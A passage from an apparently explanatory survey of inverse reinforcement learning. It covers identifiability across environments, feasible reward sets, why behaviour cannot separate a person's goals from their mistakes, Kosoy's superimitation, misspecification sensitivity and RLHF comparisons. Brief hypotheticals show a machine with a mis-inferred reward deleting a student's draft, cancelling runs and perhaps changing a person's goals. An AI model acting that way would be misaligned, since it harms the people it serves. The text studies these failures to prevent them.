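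Cao and colleagues give the general condition. Call the two discount rates γ₁ and γ₂ and the two transition functions T₁ and T₂. The pair of situations is "value-distinguishing" if, whenever two functions v₁ and v₂ satisfy

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) = v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. Each side describes a change to the reward function that would go unnoticed in one of the situations. The condition therefore rules out any change that would go unnoticed in both, except for adding the same constant everywhere. For Ana, raising d by 1 goes unnoticed in the original environment only if the reward for running falls by 0.9. Where running works half the time, the reward would have to fall by 0.45. It can't do both.

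When the condition holds, either the two policies determine the reward function up to a constant, or no single reward function fits both. In the second case, the machine learns that one of its assumptions is wrong.

A second situation doesn't help if the person's actions have too little influence on what happens next. Suppose someone chooses tea or coffee each morning, and nothing they do affects the weather. Their choices won't reveal how much they enjoy sunshine, however many discount rates or climates we observe them under.

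The two situations must also differ enough. If the second discount rate were 0.89, the first and third versions of Ana would run on 73.1% and 72.5% of mornings, and telling them apart reliably would take tens of thousands of days. Cao and colleagues make the general point that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policy become large errors in the reward function. The theorem also assumes the reward function is the same in both situations, which is reasonable for one person who moves house but much less so for two people with different discount rates.

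A known end date can replace the second environment. On the last morning, fitness no longer matters, so Ana's choice shows only whether she likes running. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour over a fixed period can identify a reward function up to a constant under three conditions: the reward function stays the same throughout, the machine knows what the final state is worth, and the available actions produce enough variety in how long the person spends in each state.

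The machine could also choose among the rows of the table by assuming that actions carry no reward of their own, which leaves only the middle row. Behaviour can refute this assumption. For example, if Ana ran on 73% of mornings when fit but on 50% when unfit, no reward function of this kind could explain her behaviour. Her actual behaviour is consistent with the assumption, but also with every other row.

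The strength of a preference is harder to recover without the bonus for unpredictability. Cao and colleagues compare their theorem with earlier work by Amin and Singh, who studied ordinary optimal behaviour in several carefully chosen environments. Observing that behaviour identifies a reward function that depends only on states, but leaves its scale unknown as well as its level.

### Which ambiguities matter

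A machine doesn't always need the exact reward function, and it may not need one at all if it only has to match the person's behaviour in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues therefore compare the ambiguity about the reward function that a data source leaves with the ambiguity that a later use can tolerate.

Two reward functions belong to the same equivalence class for a given data source if they would produce exactly the same data, even in unlimited quantity. They belong to the same class for a given use if they would lead to the same result, such as the same optimal policy. The data are sufficient for that use if any two reward functions that would produce the same data would also lead to the same result.

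| What the machine knows exactly | Changes to the reward function that it can't detect | What it can compute for the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that leaves the same actions best in every state | An optimal policy |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy with known β | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average | An optimal policy, and how often the person takes each action |
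| The full value Q of every action in every state | Moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average | All of these, and what each action is worth |

The middle row also applies to the policies that Cao and colleagues study. If the machine only watches the person act, instead of receiving the whole policy, it learns nothing about rewards for steps the person can never reach.

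Most sources are good enough if the goal is only to find an optimal policy in the same environment. One exception is error-free comparisons between outcomes, which show only their order. For example, ranking tea above water and water above coffee doesn't determine whether a gamble between tea and coffee is better than a certain glass of water.

Transfer to a new environment is harder because behaviour can reveal an action's average reward without revealing how that reward is divided among the possible results. Suppose a person sometimes carries a full tray, which spills on 10% of trips, and her behaviour shows that a trip is worth −1 on average. A spill might be worth −10 and a safe trip 0, or both might be worth −1. A spill could also be worth 226.25 and a safe trip −26.25, because 0.1 × 226.25 − 0.9 × 26.25 = −1.

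The three reward functions disagree if the machine moves to a house with a slippery floor, where half of all trips end in a spill. They value a trip there at −5, −1 and +100, so a machine that had learned the third would seek out slippery floors. Skalse and colleagues prove that such disagreement can arise wherever the transition probabilities have changed. For any values we choose for the affected actions in the new environment, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and implies those values. Data from a simulator whose physics is slightly wrong for most actions could therefore leave the reward function almost unconstrained in the real world.

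A designer would reject the reward function that assigns 226.25 to spilt tea, but because of prior knowledge, not the data. The proof also requires rewards to depend on the result of an action. If they depend only on the state and the action, nobody can move reward between results, and this kind of failure cannot occur.

Transfer can still fail. The rewards in Ana's table depend only on states and actions, and they lead to different behaviour once running works only half the time. This is consistent with the proof by Ng and colleagues that shaping is harmless in every environment, because true shaping rewards Ana according to the state she actually reaches. The table's reward for running instead includes the average effect of running in the old environment, and it stays the same when that effect changes.

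Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources can rule out reward functions that the other can't, combining them narrows the possibilities further than using either alone. But in any one environment, most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities, so they suggest collecting data from several environments. This is consistent with the theorem about pairs of situations.

### Keeping the whole set of rewards

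The machine can keep every reward function compatible with the demonstrations instead of choosing one. These functions form the feasible reward set. *Offline Inverse RL* credits Metelli and colleagues (2021) with restating the problem this way. Ana's feasible set contains a reward function for every value of d, along with versions that add a constant.

To act somewhere new, the machine has to choose a reward function. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups. To compare them, suppose a machine plans Ana's mornings in a place where running works half the time, and considers only the three reward functions in the table. The value of a run minus the value of a rest is then 1, 0.5 or −0.35, depending on the reward function.

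"Best-case" methods pick any reward function that fits the observed behaviour, with no guarantee that it is the true one. If the machine picked the third, it would cancel all her runs, and she would lose 1 each morning if the first were true. "Worst-case" methods minimise the largest possible loss. She loses at most 0.35 if the machine books a run and at most 1 if it books a rest, so it books a run. "On-average" methods assign each reward function a weight and minimise the weighted average loss. With equal weights, the average loss is about 0.38 lower for a run than for a rest, so the machine again books a run.

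The calculation depends on stopping d at three. If d can take any value, the possible loss from either choice is unlimited. Worst-case methods therefore restrict each reward to a range such as −1 to 1, and Lazzati and Metelli note that nobody knows what bias the restriction introduces.

They prefer averaging because the value of a policy under the average of several reward functions equals the average of its values under each one. The machine therefore only needs to compute the average reward function, called the centroid, and plan with it. They derive a formula for the centroid under three response models, including the optimal and Boltzmann-rational ones, and give an algorithm that estimates it from demonstrations alone.

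The average depends on the weights, and equal weights can make some policies more likely than others from the start. Suppose one street has a single café, another has two, and each café's reward is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1. Before any observation, the chance that the best café is on the second street is two thirds. Lazzati and Metelli consider this a bias, so they choose weights that make all policies equally likely. This seems reasonable if we know nothing, but the weights then depend on which streets the machine happened to watch, while a person's taste in coffee presumably doesn't.

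### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Feasible sets can also work without a precise response model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. The machine keeps the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

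Suppose the rewards for tea, coffee and cocoa are never negative and add up to 1. One person always serves coffee, which we know is at most 0.1 worse than the best drink, so cocoa could be worth as much as 0.55. Another person always serves tea, which we know is also at most 0.1 worse than the best drink. Cocoa can then be at most 0.1 better than either tea or coffee, so it can be worth at most 0.4.

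A new demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that the set becomes strictly smaller if the new demonstrator does enough that nobody had done before and has a low enough limit ε. They also bound how wrong the remaining reward functions can be about an optimal person whom the machine never sees. In one theorem, the error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and their limits are low. Another theorem doesn't need any demonstrator to be close to optimal, but it requires that for each seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator would exceed their limit if that function were true.

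These guarantees depend on correct limits. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward function, and one that is too high excludes very little. Setting a good limit requires some knowledge of how well each person performs under the true reward function, which the machine doesn't yet know. A reward function that gives each drink a third is also consistent with every demonstration, because it makes all choices equally good, just as the zero reward does in the Ng and Russell inequality. Kim and colleagues therefore add rules for choosing among the reward functions that remain. Their experiments in a grid world and with language models agreed with the theory.

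### Dynamic discrete choice

Cao and colleagues trace this question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour reveals the costs that a controller is minimising. Economists took it up in the 1970s and developed models of dynamic discrete choice, in which people choose repeatedly among a few options and each choice affects later ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews the economic and machine-learning work and shows that the two fields independently arrived at closely related mathematics, including the same formula for choice probabilities.

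Economists mainly want to predict what people will do when a policy changes. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied little, so past data offer little basis for estimating the effect of a cut. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues inferred what car owners want from their behaviour under the existing tax, then simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. These simulations apply the inferred reward function to a new environment, so they rely on the part of it that behaviour in one environment may not identify.

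Machine-learning researchers usually infer a reward function from behaviour in order to train a system from demonstrations. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences, and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. The variety of destinations in those trips probably helps identify the reward function, because the same roads have different consequences for each destination.

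The two fields also explain the randomness differently. In the economists' models, people always choose the best option, but they know things that the observer doesn't, so their choices look random to the observer. If these hidden considerations follow an extreme value distribution, the exponential formula gives the probabilities of the choices.

Ana rests on 27% of mornings. She may have a sore knee on those mornings that the machine can't see, which makes resting the right choice, or she may be resting by mistake when she should run. Both explanations give the same choice probabilities and therefore the same feasible reward set. But a machine that books a run for her every morning serves her well only if her rest days are mistakes.

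## Telling goals from mistakes

Ana's rest days may be sensible decisions or mistakes, and her choices look the same either way. So far, we have settled such questions by assuming a response model. If the designer doesn't know the right model, the machine has to infer both the model and the reward function from the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's goals and their mistakes. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The result holds even if the machine knows the environment and all of π, including what the person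 would do in situations that never arise.

### Five explanations of a late night

Suppose Ana usually goes to bed at eleven, but stays up until two whenever a new episode of her favourite series comes out, and is tired the next day. Her friends would probably say she wants to be rested but gives in to temptation. Four other explanations fit her behaviour equally well.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What a machine serving this reward function would do |
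|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Plans sensibly, but gives too much weight to pleasures close at hand | Being rested is worth more than an episode | Help her to stop at eleven |
| Indifference | Returns Ana's actual policy whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ana does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Keep her behaviour exactly as it is |
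| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ana does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Get her to do something else |
| Reversal | Flips the sign of any reward function, then plans as in "temptation" | The reward function from "temptation" with its sign flipped | Keep her awake |

The reversal works because the two minus signs cancel. If −p is the planner defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

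The indifferent planner returns Ana's policy for any reward function, so the zeros in its row could be any other values. Every reward function therefore fits her behaviour when paired with some planner. More observation doesn't help here, although Ana's behaviour in a second environment did show whether she liked running, because the policy π already covers every situation and all five explanations predict it perfectly.

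This leaves the machine with a very poor guarantee. Suppose it must pour tea or coffee, and each may be worth anything from −1 to 1. A machine that always pours tea could do 2 worse than the best choice, if tea is worth −1 and coffee 1. A machine that tosses a coin does at most 1 worse on average, and no strategy has a better guarantee. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. They conclude that without assumptions about the human's rationality, attempts to serve the human's reward function are essentially futile.

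### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference does not rule out the indifferent planner, even though that planner looks contrived.

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for Ana's policy is a million bits long. No pair of planner and reward function that fits her policy can be much shorter, because applying the planner to the reward function gives back the policy, and that step needs only a short instruction. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs each consist of the policy plus a short instruction. If each of these short instructions takes 100 bits, all three pairs are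 within about 200 bits of the shortest possible pair.

The temptation pair probably needs more information, because it has to produce the policy and also specify how much of each choice comes from desire and how much from error. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of these people has to include how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

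They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, since nobody has yet formally defined a "reasonable" pair. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about the rational answer to a puzzle after hearing an argument. If several accounts of Ana are reasonable, choosing one takes information that isn't in her policy. These disagreements are fairly good evidence for the conjecture, though they don't measure how many extra bits are needed.

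The reversal is a more serious problem because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Flipping two signs adds only a few bits to a pair of any length, so a machine can't use simplicity to tell what Ana wants from the exact opposite.

Both results assume a reasonable programming language, one in which operations such as flipping a sign take little code. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair has a one-character name, but they would need to know the correct pair first. Other measures of simplicity don't help much. If we count running time, the indifferent pair is as fast as the policy. If we limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function, some of the bad pairs easily stay within the limit. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex doesn't rule out bad pairs either, because we could use the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy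 pair in the rest.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for these beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They see the theorem as an instance of David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

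A few weak assumptions rule out the worst explanations. If people usually get more of what they want than they would by acting at random, we can discard the indifferent, anti-greedy and reversed versions of Ana. If they care about the results of their actions, not the actions themselves, we can discard the greedy version too. Even with these assumptions, we can't tell whether Ana gives in to temptation or simply likes the series more than being rested, which is what her friends would argue about.

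More information about a person might settle what their goals are. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that loses only if he has the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want Bob to win, to charm him, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

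If we could read Alice's algorithm, we might see whether she wants to win or lose. One possible algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%. But reading the algorithm helps only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and a human brain has no labels. We could also watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but note that our conclusion would already depend on many normative assumptions about her.

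### Learning the biases from data

If we can't list every bias, we might train a system to find them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. Their motivating example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a machine that assumes the student overvalues short-term pleasures might conclude that writing late at night is one of those pleasures, and delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

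The planner is a neural network that receives a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. The researchers can adjust the network to match observed behaviour, or hold it fixed and adjust the reward function instead.

To avoid the impossibility result, Shah et al. (2019) assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a reversed planner can also be the same in every task, so they tried adding each of two further assumptions. The first is that the person's rewards are known in some tasks. The machine learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer rewards in the others. The second is that the person is close to optimal. The machine first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents and then adjusts to the observed behaviour. Both assumptions are normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

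The demonstrators were twelve simulated agents moving around small grids with a few good and bad squares. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some failed to foresee that they would stop at a small nearby reward on the way to a larger one. Half of the agents also chose noisily. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a machine obtained by planning with the rewards it had inferred.

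| Simulated demonstrator | Assumes optimal choices, exact planner | Assumes Boltzmann-rational choices, network | Learns planner from known goals | Learns planner, starting from optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98% | 74% | 87% | 89% |
| Short-sighted | 88% | 77% | 81% | 83% |
| Overconfident | 98% | 71% | 82% | 87% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Boltzmann-rational, fails to foresee temptation | 48% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
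| Average of all twelve | 72% | 80% | 90% | 86% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But for agents without noise, an exact planner with a wrong assumption often did better than a network that had learned the bias, because the network planned only approximately. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from using a network.

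The task may also have made the biases look less important than they are, because a machine that assumes optimal behaviour can still find the best square and go there as long as the agent it observes ends up on that square. Real tasks often require more than finding one good place. People may also have different biases in different kinds of task, so a constant planner is a strong assumption.

When the researchers removed the initial training on optimal agents, gave the network no known goals, and trained the planner and the rewards together, the machine obtained only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet it predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions on new maps 72% of the time, compared with at most 64% for the other methods. This result fits Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which allows a model to predict people well and still be useless as a guide to what they want.

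### Scoring how well a policy pursues a goal

Kosoy disagrees that behaviour alone is such a poor guide. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she proposes judging each candidate goal by how well it explains the policy as an attempt to achieve that goal. Her measure is

g₀(π) = max over U of [K(π′) − K(U)]

where π′ is the simplest policy that achieves the goal U at least as well as π does. K is Kolmogorov complexity, and U is a utility function that scores whole histories. A fixed prior over environments determines how well a policy does on average. The measure is large if the goal is short to state but hard to achieve as well as this person achieves it. The goals that produce the highest score, or come close, are the candidates for what the person wants.

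Here are some invented numbers for a policy that takes 10,000 bits to describe:

| Candidate goal | Bits to state the goal | Bits for the simplest policy that does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | 1,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| "Behave exactly like this person" | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Nothing matters | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The opposite of the intended goal | 1,010 | 100 | −910 |

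The goal of behaving exactly like this person fails because it takes as many bits to state as the person's policy. A goal under which nothing matters fails because every policy does equally well, including the shortest. The opposite of the person's actual goal fails because the person is so bad at it that a trivial policy, such as doing nothing, does at least as well.

Kosoy's proposal is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. They showed that simplicity alone isn't enough to identify the right pair of planner and reward function, and she adds the assumption that people are good at getting what they want. This is also a normative assumption, but it is short and general, and it removes the need to list human biases one by one.

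It may still have trouble with Ana's late nights. We could add "except when there is a new episode" to the goal of being rested. The exception makes the goal longer, but it also makes the simplest successful policy longer, so the goal may score about the same with or without it. A mistake that Ana makes reliably could then look like part of her goal.

The measure also needs a better notion of complexity, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A short program that tried every possible plan could count as the simplest policy even if it took billions of years to run. Kosoy says the measure has the same problems as AIXI, the idealised agent mentioned in the first section, and will need to change as researchers solve them.

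Kosoy also conjectured that if a policy is perfectly optimal for two utility functions, the two functions must be equivalent in a certain local sense. A reader asked whether one could change the utility function far from anything the policy does, and the discussion showed that the conjecture was false. We can take any action that the policy never takes and set the utility of everything that follows it to 0, the lowest possible value. This changes the utility function, but the policy remains optimal. Kosoy thinks other versions of the conjecture may be true.

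### Superimitation

If the measure worked, the machine could learn a person's goal and pursue it more effectively than the person does, which Kosoy calls superimitation. Ordinary imitation would copy everything Ana does, including her late nights.

Superimitation needs a person's whole policy, but a machine observes only what the person actually does. It is also unclear where to draw the boundary of the person. The output might be muscle movements or signals leaving the brain, and it might include thoughts the person never expresses. If we attach sensors to someone's muscles, the machine may learn about the sensors instead of the person.

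Kosoy proposes treating the person as a program that the universe is running. The program determines what the person would do in every situation, including those that never occur. This is a version of reverse engineering, except that the machine would itself have to find the description of the person. The proposal relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical framework that Kosoy helped develop for describing which computations take place in a universe.

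In each hypothesis about the universe, the machine would look for programs that score highly as agents and try to pick out the user. It would discard any hypothesis in which it found no user or more than one, and infer the user's utility function in each of the rest. It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using the utility function it inferred for each.

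Kosoy suggests helping the machine identify its user by starting it in a room with one person. The person can see everything the machine outputs, and the machine can watch the person through a camera, so each affects the other quickly and directly. No other agent has such a close causal connection with the machine then. The machine can use the same reasoning to identify when it begins to affect the person. It would serve the goals the person had before that moment, so it would gain nothing by changing the person's goals afterward. If the room contained another agent, however, the machine might pick the wrong one, a risk Kosoy compares to the film *The Fly*, in which a scientist shares a teleporter with an insect.

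Much of the proposal remains conjecture. Kosoy describes it as informal and fairly speculative, and several parts of it depend on unsolved problems:

- The machine can infer a utility function almost perfectly only for an agent that is already close to optimal, and nobody can do much better than such an agent. For anyone else, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the gains from pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy suggests giving the machine faster computers than the person has, but there is no proof that this would be enough.
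- The user and the machine need similar beliefs about the world. Kosoy conjectures that two agents of the kind her framework describes will come to agree if they live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. It is unclear whether humans are agents of this kind.
- The original framework couldn't represent a wish that certain computations should not happen, so the machine might ignore such a wish. Kosoy later reported a solution that seems satisfactory.

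Some critics object that humans have no utility function. Kosoy replies that when we ask which machine we should build, we already assume that we have values and can choose according to them. This is a good reason to use the model, but it doesn't show that a person with conflicting or changing wishes has only one utility function. Kosoy accepts that the theory may need to be extended for such people, but prefers to understand the simple case first.

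### What a slightly wrong response model costs

Most methods avoid these difficulties by assuming a response model, which is never exactly right. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose again that Ana runs on 73% of mornings. If the machine assumes the wrong value of β, it will misjudge how strongly she prefers running but still conclude that she prefers it. Skalse and Abate prove a general form of this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A machine that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices can still find an optimal policy if the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one.

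A small mistake about the discount rate can do more damage. Ana's true rate is 0.9, and her behaviour shows that the value of the run itself plus 0.9 times the value of a fit day equals 1. If the machine thinks the rate is 0.89, it may infer that she values the run at 179 and a fit day at −200, because 179 − 0.89 × 200 = 1. If it then plans for her with the correct rate, it values each run at 179 − 0.9 × 200 = −1 and cancels them all.

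A sensible prior would exclude these absurd rewards. If a fit day must be worth between −3 and 3, the error is at most 0.03. But the response model and the data don't exclude such rewards, which is why *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

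Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan were more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They also constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward function, but identified conditions under which those errors are at most proportional to the error in the response model.

Under the exponential formula, a small error about how often someone makes a choice matters most when that choice is rare. With β = 1, the difference in value between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If someone picks the better option 73% of the time and our estimate is wrong by one percentage point, the inferred difference changes by only about 0.05. But if someone picks the worse option once in a million choices and we think they do so once in a thousand, we infer a difference of 6.9 instead of 13.8, even though our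 estimate is off by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Errors about which options the person had, as with the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts, also vary in how much harm they do. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Dragan found in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* that some kinds neither help nor harm on average. So it makes sense to check first the parts of a response model that can do the most damage if they are wrong.

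### Mistakes and uncertainty as evidence

A person's bias can make their behaviour more informative if the machine knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their path doesn't show which is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. A machine that knows the person is an optimist can tell which reward they prefer, but one that thinks they are rational will also wrongly conclude that they don't much mind the danger.

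Uncertainty about the facts can help in the same way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021), which studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. If tests for a disease were perfect, almost any doctor would treat the sick and send the healthy home, so we would learn nothing about how a particular doctor weighs a missed case against a needless treatment.

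Now suppose the tests give only probabilities, and the doctor treats patients with a 15% chance of the disease but not those with a 5% chance. At 15%, the doctor accepts 85 needless treatments per 100 patients to catch 15 cases, so a missed case must be at least about 5.7 times as bad as a needless treatment. At 5%, the doctor won't accept 95 needless treatments to catch 5 cases, so a missed case is at most 19 times as bad. The doctor's choices for patients with chances in between would narrow the range further.

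Laidlaw and Russell prove that a person's preferences are easier to identify from decisions made under more uncertainty. With enough uncertainty, an observer can recover the person's exact trade-off even if they don't decide optimally. The result covers separate decisions between two options and does not automatically extend to long sequences of actions.

### People who are still learning what they like

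A person may also make fewer mistakes with experience, like the film viewer in the first section. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two kinds of learner.

The film viewer was a no-regret learner, whose average regret per choice shrinks to zero. A machine that copies the viewer's last choice has total regret of at most 1 + f(T), where f(T) is an upper bound on the viewer's own total regret over T rounds. This is because the machine's regret in each round is the viewer's regret in the round before. The extra 1 covers the first round, when the machine has to guess. If the viewer's situation changes, the machine can copy what they last did in the same state. It has to guess once for each state, so the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

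Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover how much a viewer likes each genre from choices that leave the viewer with no regret. They imagine a viewer who picks thrillers every time. This viewer has no regret if they enjoy only thrillers or if they enjoy all genres equally. The machine sees the same choices in both cases, so its estimates must be far from the truth in at least one of them, however long it watches.

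The other kind of learner is a viewer who keeps making mistakes. They choose Boltzmann-rationally according to their current opinion of each genre, and these opinions gradually approach the truth. The machine counts how often the viewer picks each genre and applies the exponential formula in reverse. Suppose the viewer picks thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and horror films 10%. With β = 1, thrillers are worth log(70/20) = 1.25 more than comedies, and comedies are worth log(20/10) = 0.69 more than horror films.

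Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of these estimates shrinks to zero if the viewer learns fast enough and doesn't neglect any genre too much. As with any Boltzmann-rational person, the machine must know β and fix the overall level of the rewards. The upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest choice, so it is ten times as large when the viewer picks their rarest genre 1% of the time as when they pick it 10% of the time.

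| What the machine tries to do | No-regret learner | Learner who approaches Boltzmann-rational choice |
|---|---|---|
| Choose nearly as well as possible | Proved | Conjectured |
| Match the choice probabilities that the true rewards would produce | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| Learn how much each option is worth | Impossible in general | Proved, if the machine knows β |

Each entry covers both repeated choices in a single state and environments with several states, so four of the twelve results are conjectures. A weaker form of one conjecture follows from the proved result for a single state. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the option that looks best is at most 2ε worse than the best option. The conjectures would give guarantees that do not weaken as some choices become rarer.

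Boltzmann-rational learners reveal more because they never stop choosing options they like less. Real people probably fall somewhere between the two models. After years of thrillers, a viewer may still watch an occasional comedy, but perhaps because a friend chose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that matching Boltzmann-rational probabilities exactly would require perfect estimates of each option's value, which people with limited time and attention don't have.

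## Asking questions and comparing outcomes

A machine that watches someone choose thrillers every night can't tell whether they prefer comedies to horror films, but it could ask. A query is a step in the protocol where the machine chooses what the human responds to. The machine might ask a yes-or-no question, show two outcomes and ask which is better, or request a demonstration from a starting point it picks. In passive observation, the machine sees only the choices the person happens to face, and the same uninformative choice may recur for years.

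### How much one answer can tell

Suppose the human has one of 1,024 equally likely objectives and answers yes-or-no questions without error. The machine can always ask a question that splits the remaining candidates in half, which leaves 512 after one answer, 256 after two and one after ten. Nine answers wouldn't be enough, because they can form only 512 patterns. Each answer carries at most one bit, and identifying one candidate among 1,024 takes ten.

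If each answer is right only 80% of the time, it carries at most

1 + 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

The machine then needs at least 10 / 0.278, or about 36 answers on average, to become nearly certain.

| Share of answers that are right | Bits per answer | Minimum average number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 36 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 344 |
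| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

These are minimums, and a simple strategy needs more answers. If 80% of answers are correct, the machine could repeat each of the ten original questions until one answer was four ahead of the other. This would take about 66 answers and get all ten questions right about 96% of the time. To get closer to the minimum of 36, the machine has to choose each question based on all the earlier answers.

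The calculation also assumes that a person's mistakes are independent of each other. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Wenjun Cao, 2025) considers a more fundamental limit on how much information people can convey. In its model, a person first forms a judgement about what they want and then expresses it as feedback. Each stage has a limited capacity, and the second can't restore information lost in the first, so the feedback carries no more information than the stage with the smaller capacity allows.

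His main lower bound concerns M equally likely objectives, each with its own suitable action. The right action costs at most ε, and an action that suits a different objective costs at least ε + Δ. If C is the capacity in bits, the machine's average loss is at least

(ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

or zero if this is negative. With 1,024 objectives, a loss of 1 for any wrong action and a capacity of four bits, the machine must act wrongly at least half the time. Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome the bound. That is true if C limits everything the machine can learn about the objective. But 36 independent answers can together carry ten bits, so someone who merely slips now and then is no obstacle. Someone who can't tell two outcomes apart is, because every further answer comes from the same blurred judgement.

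*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) predicts that the number of comparisons a machine needs grows in proportion to the gap between its capacity and the human's. It predicts only the form of the relationship, since nobody knows the relevant quantities for a large language model. The assumed one to two bits per comparison is also too high for a choice between two options, which can carry at most one bit.

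### Pairwise comparisons

Developers of chatbots rely heavily on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The usual response model is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the two-option case of the exponential formula with β set to 1:

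P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

As before, someone who picks tea over water 73% of the time values tea at about 1 more than water. If they also pick water over coffee 73% of the time, tea is worth about 2 more than coffee to them, so they should pick tea over coffee 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, the response model is wrong. Comparisons can expose some errors in the model this way, but a person who reliably preferred the worse option would pass this test.

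*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a result by Skalse and colleagues about what a machine can learn from unlimited comparisons. If people compare complete trajectories and see everything that happens in them, their choice probabilities determine the return (total discounted reward) of every possible trajectory, up to one constant added to all the returns. The machine can then find an optimal policy, though it still may not know the reward for each step, as with the robot's trip by way of the counter.

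### Coverage and pessimism

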